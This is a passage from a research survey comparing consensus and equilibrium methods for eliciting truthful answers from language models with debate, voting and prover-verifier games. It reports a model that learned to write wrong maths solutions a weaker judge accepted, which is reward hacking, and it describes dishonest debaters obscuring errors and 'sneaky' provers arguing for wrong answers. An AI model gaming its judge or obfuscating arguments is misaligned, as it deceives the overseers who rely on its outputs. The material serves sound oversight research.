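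Their experiments show that training can find one. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews and trained probes on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. The probes' accuracy on whether a review was positive fell to 50%, which is chance. In many training runs, they instead identified the added word perfectly. When the prompt mentioned what a character called Alice thought of the review, the probes learned to predict Alice's opinion. A widespread misconception could mislead a probe in the same way, since it is also a prominent opinion that may not be true.

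Farquhar and colleagues also note that a simpler method, without the consistency loss, was about 97% to 98% as effective in the original experiments. As with equilibrium ranking, much of the benefit seems to come from how the method prepares its inputs.

### Consistency across many questions

Internal Coherence Maximization looks for labels that fit together across a whole set of questions. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, give a model a list of claims and search for the set of "true" and "false" labels with the highest value of

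α × (how well the model predicts each label from all the others) − (number of contradictions)

The weight α balances the two parts. The search starts with a few random labels, often eight. It then repeatedly picks a claim, gives it the label that is most probable under the model given the other labels, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps the change if the total rises, and sometimes if it falls. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the labels.

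With this method, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters classified TruthfulQA reference answers as true or false with 90.9% accuracy. It reached 92.0% when trained on the true labels, while contrast-consistent search reached 63.0%. These results are the strongest evidence that consistency can bring out what a model knows. A model that recognises most true claims can use them to work out which distinction the labels should follow. The consensus game lacks this advantage because it treats each question separately.

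The result has limits. The surface features that Namjoo and colleagues found may make the labels easier to predict, and Wen and colleagues could not check whether Llama had seen the benchmark in training. The method also depends on the model already having the right concept. When the "better" of two poems was secretly defined as the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than guessing. Without the check for contradictions, it sometimes gave every claim the same label, which is as uninformative as the lookout always hanging one lantern.

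Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested several related methods, including contrast-consistent search and a less compute-intensive relative of Internal Coherence Maximization, on harder data. When prompts for maths problems said that a character agreed with one of the solutions, most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points. On political statements, the prompt asked whether each claim was factually correct, yet nearly all the methods' answers matched the statements' political leaning better than their factual correctness. Asking for correctness in the prompt, as the consensus game does, therefore does not guarantee that the scores measure it.

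*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), a theoretical paper, treats several such methods as ways to make a model's answers more likely as a set. It proves that this improves accuracy when the pretrained model already closely approximates the process that produced the data. That condition is least likely to hold for common misconceptions.

### Training the two modes to agree

If agreement reliably produced truth, training a model to agree with itself should make it more accurate. RankAlign, a 2025 method by Rodriguez and colleagues, tests this. It takes two question-and-answer pairs and trains the discriminator to give a higher probability of "yes" to the one that is more likely under the generator. The generator and discriminator share the same weights, so the training can change the generator too.

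The table shows the scores of Gemma-2-2B before and after training. The generator's score is the mean reciprocal rank of the correct answer, which is 100 if that answer is always the model's first choice and 50 if it is always the second. In the first two rows, the discriminator's score is the chance that a correct answer outscores an incorrect one. In the last two, it is the share of correct answers that the discriminator accepts.

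| Task | Correlation between modes | Discriminator | Generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a category | 76.4 → 94.2 | 97.0 → 93.5 | 19.4 → 22.1 |
| Finding a synonym | 58.4 → 76.6 | 86.1 → 87.0 | 17.9 → below 1 |
| Predicting the last word | 6.1 → 60.0 | 90.8 → 67.7 | 79.0 → 52.9 |
| Trivia questions | 19.4 → 56.8 | 63.7 → 39.8 | 52.8 → 9.6 |

Agreement rose sharply on every task, but the generator became much worse on three of them. On trivia, the generator and the discriminator both got worse as they came to agree. Training two Llama models in the same way had little effect on their generators' accuracy on the last two tasks, so the damage is not inevitable.

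FLORA, the 2026 method of Rodriguez and colleagues, instead trains the generator to follow the discriminator, after correcting the generator's scores for how common each answer is. The researchers chose tasks on which the discriminator was the better judge, and they also trained on some correct labels. On programming exercises, they measured how often the corrected score was higher for a correct program than for an incorrect one.

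| Training | Gemma-4-31B: accuracy | Correlation | Qwen-3.5-9B: accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.9 | 22.4 | 65.7 | 30.4 |
| Correct labels only | 84.5 | 28.5 | 94.1 | 56.3 |
| RankAlign | 86.9 | 40.9 | 90.2 | 69.5 |
| FLORA, with a prompt for wrong answers | 94.2 | 76.3 | 88.9 | 68.5 |

With Gemma, FLORA gave the highest accuracy and the closest agreement without making the discriminator worse. With Qwen, training on labels alone gave the best accuracy but the weakest agreement of the three trained versions. Agreement seems to help when a weaker mode learns from a better one, but a more consistent model is not always more accurate. Rodriguez and colleagues did not show that FLORA improves the answer a model gives by greedy decoding.

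### A test protocol

A test of equilibrium search should begin by recording which mode was right on each question before the search. The invented results below for 1,000 questions show why.

| Before the search | Questions | Right after the search |
|---|---|---|
| Both modes right | 300 | 295 |
| Only the generator right | 210 | 130 |
| Only the discriminator right | 180 | 150 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 120 | 2 |
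| Both wrong, different answers | 190 | 23 |
| Total | 1,000 | 600 |

The generator starts with 510 right answers and the search ends with 600, a gain of nine points. The search corrected 175 answers and introduced 85 new errors. It fixed only two of the shared errors, which are listed in the fourth row. A method that reached the same total with few new errors would be safer than one that changed many more answers to get there.

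Filling in the same table for self-contrastive ranking and for the normalised product would show which corrections need the search.

The researchers need to measure stability separately from accuracy. They could run the search with several wordings of each prompt and count how often the answer stays the same, with separate counts for right and wrong answers. If a method makes wrong answers more stable, it also makes them harder to notice. The researchers could also add a character's opinion to the prompt, as Farquhar and colleagues did, and count how often the agreed answer follows that opinion.

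People or a tested judging model should mark the answers for truthfulness, because word overlap is too crude a measure. The 476 cleaned TruthfulQA pairs would suit a ranking test. But with only two candidates, the search mostly reproduces the normalised product, so the test also needs questions with more options.

Calibration needs a separate check before and after the search. If the discriminator's confidence after the search is 0.99 for a group of questions and it is right on 61% of them, it is overconfident by 38 percentage points.

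The test should include some questions for which every candidate is false. Canavan and colleagues found that the methods they tested were about as confident about political value judgements as about maths solutions. The consensus game is likely to have a similar weakness, because the generator must send some candidate for "correct" even if all of them are false.

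## Comparing the search with debate between models

Jacob and colleagues describe equilibrium ranking as a variant of multi-agent debate that uses regret minimisation. They are comparing it with a method that Du and colleagues introduced in 2023, in which several copies of a model read one another's answers and revise their own. Researchers also use "debate" for a different method, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. In that method, two models argue for opposing answers in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model.

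### The Obama question in three procedures

In equilibrium search, the generator and discriminator come to agree on Honolulu or Chicago without either learning why the other prefers a city.

Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) describe the method of Du and colleagues in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*. Each model first answers alone. In later rounds, it sees the others' previous responses and keeps or changes its answer, and a majority vote decides at the end. Suppose two copies of a model say Obama was born in Chicago because he built a career there, and a third says Honolulu and mentions his Hawaiian birth certificate. The first two may switch to Honolulu because of the certificate, or the third may give in to the majority. The models receive no reward during the exchange, so this kind of debate, which might be called revising debate, is not strictly a game.

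In adversarial debate, one model argues for Chicago and the other for Honolulu. Each tries to narrow the dispute to something the judge can check, such as the place named on the birth certificate. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a computer program. The debaters disagree about one function, then about one step in it, and finally about which version of a library is installed. A person can look that up without understanding the rest of the program.

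| | Equilibrium search | Revising debate | Adversarial debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs | Shared | None | Opposed |
| What passes between the players | Probabilities | Answers and reasons | Arguments |
| Who decides | The final strategies | A majority vote | A judge |
| Can new reasoning enter? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Main cost | Scoring each candidate | Writing and rereading answers every round | Writing and judging arguments |
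| What an equilibrium should guarantee | Agreement near the starting policies | Nothing, as there is no game | A true answer, under strong assumptions |

The comparison with debate by Jacob and colleagues fits debate in which models revise their answers in one respect, since in both methods the participants respond to each other repeatedly and tend towards agreement. But in equilibrium search they don't exchange reasons, which could correct an error they all start with. If all the model's scores wrongly favour Chicago as someone's birthplace, the search cannot bring in evidence such as a birth certificate to correct them.

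### Why opposed payoffs reward exposing an error

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple form of opposed payoffs. One player, Alice, answers a question, and another, Bob, criticises the answer. A judging model then votes eight times on whether Alice is right. Alice's payoff is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is the remaining share.

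Suppose Alice answers "Chicago". The table uses invented votes to compare Bob's payoff under this rule with what he would get if he shared Alice's payoff.

| Bob's response | Votes for Alice | Bob's payoff, opposed | Bob's payoff, shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with her | 6 of 8 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Points to the Honolulu birth certificate | 1 of 8 | 0.875 | 0.125 |

If Bob exposes the error, his payoff rises by 0.625 when the payoffs are opposed and falls by 0.625 when they are shared. The discriminator in the consensus game shares its payoff with the generator, so it also loses by exposing the error whenever the generator sends Chicago for "correct".

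In the consensus game, opposed payoffs alone would leave players undecided if their starting policies were neutral. Debate therefore needs both opposed payoffs and a judge whose verdict depends on something outside the game.

Bob is rewarded for winning, whether or not he is right. If Alice had correctly said "Honolulu" and Bob cut her votes from seven to three by inventing a hospital record from Chicago, he would gain 0.5. The case for debate therefore depends on true criticism being easier to defend than false criticism.

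### What theory needs for honesty to win

Irving and colleagues proved that a judge with limited computing power can settle very hard problems by watching two powerful debaters. The debaters keep splitting a claim into smaller ones until they reach one the judge can check. However, the proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider too strong. An honest debater with limited computing power may know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the mistake.

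Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a dispute over whether a huge number is prime. A quick test can show that the number has a factor, although finding the factor may be practically impossible. A dishonest debater can divide all the smaller numbers into ranges and claim that no range contains a factor. One of these claims is false, but the honest opponent can't tell which one to challenge. The researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it had already appeared in earlier experiments.

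Their solution, prover-estimator debate, gives the opponent an easier job:

1. The prover, Alice, gives an answer and supports it with several smaller claims.
2. The estimator, Bob, assigns probabilities to those claims.
3. Alice picks a claim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat the process on that claim. In the last round, human judgement settles the matter.

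Alice gains if she correctly says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and she gains more when the error is larger. Bob loses whatever she gains. In the example of the huge number, suppose one of ten ranges contains a factor and nobody knows which. Bob can give each range a 10% chance of containing it. Alice can't point to any estimate that is badly wrong, so she gains little from the trick, and Bob never has to find the factor.

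For the Obama question, Alice might argue for Chicago by claiming that a hospital there recorded the birth and that Obama's mother lived in the city that summer. Bob can give both claims low probabilities. Alice would then have to show that the probabilities should be higher.

The guarantee rests on four main assumptions:

- Human judgement is right about the simplest claims, where the debate ends.
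- An honest Alice can find a way of splitting the problem in which she knows the answer to every smaller claim.
- Her argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the smaller claims have only a limited effect on the conclusion. If each smaller claim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have a probability of at most ρ × ε of being wrong, for some fixed number ρ.
- Training reaches a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob responds to it as well as possible.

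As an example of stability, suppose two thirds of the studies on a drug find that it works, and someone claims that most studies support it. Overturning a quarter of the favourable studies would remove the majority, so ρ is 4. A true argument without a stable version loses, because the protocol can't distinguish it from a false one. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which led to an error in the main theorem. The July 2026 version corrects it.

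If these conditions hold often enough, Alice answers correctly on more than 1 − 5ε of questions, where ε is now a chosen error level. For this guarantee, the second and third conditions may each fail on at most a fraction ε / ρ^(d+1) of questions, where d is the number of times the debate splits a claim. With ρ = 4, three splits and ε = 1%, guaranteeing more than 95% accuracy allows each of these conditions to fail on at most one question in 25,600. The bound on Bob's computation also rises steeply with the number of smaller claims per split, and is about 84 million times higher for ten claims than for two.

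The theorem for debate relies on strong assumptions, but under them an equilibrium leads to a true answer. No similar theorem is possible for the consensus game on its own, because its payoffs and penalties don't depend on the truth.

### Whether debate makes judges more accurate

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had stronger models solve programming problems and visual puzzles while weaker models judged the answers. They compared debate with consultancy, in which the model that wrote the answer defends it unopposed. The last column shows how much debate changed the judge's macro-F1, a score from 0 to 100 that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers.

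| Debating model | Judge | Task | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |

In the first three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the criticism for itself. In the last two, the critic had no clear advantage, and judges tended to summarise its objections without testing them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule. Where debate helped, judges accepted wrong answers 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less often. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single independent critique provided most of the benefit.

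*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested people as well as models. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific or technological development, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half of them started with a false belief about the general topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate but stayed almost the same after consultancy (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

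The rise is statistically significant, but the final score of 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The percentages are consistent with 92 participants, too few to show that this score is reliably better than guessing. When the second question concerned a related statement that the debaters had not discussed, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which could easily be due to chance. The best result came from combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence or a similar measure of support, which raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

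Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, but the drop was not quite statistically significant.

Other studies with people also have conflicting results. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that debate raised accuracy on claims about COVID-19 from 63.2% to 70.1%, with similar gains for people with mainstream views and those with sceptical views. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), the most confident judges were right less than half the time.

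Debate can also affect what a model learns. Kenton and colleagues trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on maths problems, using verdicts from a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Without a critic, the model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, its accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% when the researchers trained it on verified answers.

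The more useful result is that accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued. This matters because someone without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training. The result depended on limiting critiques to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured longer text.

### Whether discussion beats a vote

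When models revise their answers during a debate, they still end with several answers, so this kind of debate should be compared with a vote on answers the models wrote separately. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) give a mathematical reason to expect little difference between the two. They treat a model's belief as a tally of answers, to which the model adds the answers it reads.

Suppose a model's tally has three votes for Honolulu and two for Chicago, which amounts to a 60% belief in Honolulu. It then reads five answers from models with the same belief. On average, three of these are Honolulu and two are Chicago, which brings the tally to six and four, still 60%. A single discussion may raise or lower the belief, but the average stays the same. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale.

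Choi and colleagues tested this with five copies of a model on seven benchmarks. The table gives average accuracy, using the best of nine debate set-ups for each model.

| Model | One answer | Best debate | Vote without debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.05 | 73.77 | 76.91 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.03 | 69.90 | 72.42 |

With Qwen, the debate trails the vote only because of arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and the debate scored 76%. On the other six benchmarks, the debate was slightly ahead, at 73.4% to 73.2%. With Llama, the vote still leads by about two points when arithmetic is excluded.

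The vote in that comparison also used fewer generated answers than the debate. Ferreira and colleagues gave both methods the same number, comparing three models that debated for three rounds with nine separate answers. They averaged the results of 23 open models:

| Benchmark | One answer | Debate | Vote on nine answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 |
| GSM8K | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
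| MMLU | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 |

The only statistically significant difference was on CommonsenseQA, where the vote did better. Debate used 3.4 times as many tokens in total because the models had to reread one another's answers. Nearly all of the benefit of debate came from the first exchange. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) likewise reports that debate between identical models with 7 to 8 billion parameters used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as having each model correct its own work, with no gain in accuracy.

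In *When Debate Helps*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that debate with Qwen3-4B averaged 74.8% over eight sets of questions, compared with 71.6% for a vote on 20 answers. Most of this lead comes from 60 questions on morality, where debate scored 50% and the vote 30%. Without them, debate averages 78.3% and the vote 77.5%.

A second experiment gives better evidence that discussion itself can help. Zhao and colleagues used the same procedure to choose a final answer before and after the models' discussion. The chosen answer was correct 76.5% of the time with the models' first answers and 78.5% after three rounds of discussion.

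They argue that debate can beat a vote only if at least one model proposes the right answer when the majority is wrong and the others can recognise it. In one test with four models, at least one initially had the right answer on 84.0% of questions, but a vote gave the right answer on only 72.3%. Debate raised accuracy to 76.3%, closing about a third of the gap. Models also responded to the quality of the reasoning. When the researchers removed all mention of the answers, correct reasoning still favoured the right answer more than incorrect reasoning of the same length did.

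This is compatible with the theorem of Choi and colleagues, which assumes that models only count answers. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that average belief in the right answer can rise if models give more weight to confident answers and those answers tend to be right more often. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) reaches a similar result for models that have learned to criticise answers accurately. Confidence and accurate criticism both give the models information about which answer is right.

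In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had models discuss 50 opinion questions and found that they kept their original choice in 92% to 97% of comparisons, although they reported strong agreement far less often under hostile instructions than under friendly ones. Equilibrium search, by contrast, can bring both the generator and the discriminator to near-certainty without giving either any reasons.

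### ECON: an equilibrium in place of messages

*From Debate to Equilibrium* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proposes ECON, a method that lies between equilibrium search and debate in which models revise their answers. A coordinating model sends a short strategy to several other models, which answer without ever reading one another's responses. The coordinator then combines their answers.

A small neural network, called a belief network, learns to predict how the other models will behave and uses the predictions to set its own model's temperature and repetition penalty. Training rewards each model for giving an answer that resembles the coordinator's final answer, for doing well on the task and for contributing to the group.

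The aim is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, in which no model can expect a higher reward by changing its own strategy, given what it believes about the others. Xie and colleagues prove that such an equilibrium exists under certain conditions. But each model's strategy here consists of those two settings, so the theorem does not directly establish whether the answer is true.

The table compares ECON with three rounds of debate, using Llama 3.1 70B.

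| Benchmark | Debate: accuracy | ECON: accuracy | Debate: tokens | ECON: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 71.6 | 81.5 | 2,155 | 1,630 |
| GSM8K | 86.3 | 92.7 | 1,392 | 1,132 |
| GSM-Hard (GSM8K with larger numbers) | 42.0 | 51.4 | 3,031 | 1,519 |

ECON is more accurate than debate and uses fewer tokens, but its belief networks were trained and the debating models were not. Without the coordinator's advice, ECON's accuracy on MATH fell to 71.4%, almost the same as debate's. The gain therefore can't be credited to the equilibrium alone.

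For the Obama question, the coordinator might advise the models to consider official birth records. This could lead them to an answer they wouldn't have given without the advice, whereas equilibrium search can't add new answers. But if they all still said Chicago, they would earn a high reward for agreeing with the final answer. Only the reward for doing well on the task could discourage the error, and only if its score reflected the truth.

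### Prover-verifier games

Prover-verifier games train one model to write solutions and a weaker one to check them. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes a loss of accuracy that Kirchner and colleagues found in 2024 and called the legibility tax. A model trained to write checkable solutions to school maths problems reached about 60% accuracy, while one trained only to be correct reached 80%.

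Kim and Lee avoid it by dividing the work among four roles:

- The solver learns to get the right answer, and then stays fixed.
- The faithful translator rewrites the solver's work so that it is easier to check, keeping the same answer.
- The sneaky translator receives the correct answer and writes a convincing argument for a wrong one.
- The verifier learns to accept correct solutions and reject incorrect ones, using known answers.

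In Kim and Lee's experiment, the solver was right on 57.0% of maths problems, and the translated solutions were right on 56.9%. A model trained to be both correct and checkable scored 22.3%, though Kim and Lee note that it had no chance to reason before writing its proof, which may also have lowered its score. They did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

A proof shows that, at an equilibrium of the game between a translator and a verifier, the translator keeps the solver's answer, and the verifier accepts the translator's correct solutions and rejects every incorrect one. The proof doesn't show that training will reach this equilibrium. The equilibrium is still much more informative than one in the consensus game, because known answers determine the verifier's payoff. If the solver said that Obama was born in Chicago, the faithful translator would have to defend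 Chicago too, but the verifier would gain by rejecting it even though the solver and translator agreed.

The drawback is that someone must supply correct answers during training. Equilibrium search needs no labels or training, and adversarial debate can work without labels if its judge is good enough.

### Combining the methods

Jacob and colleagues say that equilibrium ranking can work alongside methods in which models reason in text. They tested this only on GSM8K, where ranking sampled solutions did little better than a majority vote. The evidence on debate suggests other combinations that may be more useful.

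Equilibrium search could use several models' answers as its candidate set. It would be best to collect these answers before the models debate, because debate tends to remove alternatives. In a test by Zhao and colleagues, at least one model had the right answer on 84.0% of questions at the start, but on only 76.3% after five rounds. Equilibrium search run after the debate could not recover the answers lost during it.

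Another option is to give the discriminator a critique of each candidate before it scores them. Elasky and colleagues found that one critique provides most of debate's benefit, which makes this option attractive. With four candidates, it would require four short critiques and no further exchange. If a critique mentioned the Honolulu birth certificate, the discriminator's score for Chicago could fall before the search began. The critic should be better than the discriminator at spotting errors, so using the same model for both may not help.

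A trained verifier could also replace the discriminator, but the usual normalisation would discard one of its most useful abilities, which is to show when all the candidates are probably wrong. If the verifier gave each of four candidates a 5% chance of being correct, the formula for the discriminator's starting policy would turn each score into 50%, just as if the verifier had scored every candidate at 50%. A program should therefore check the original scores first and look for new candidates if they are all low.
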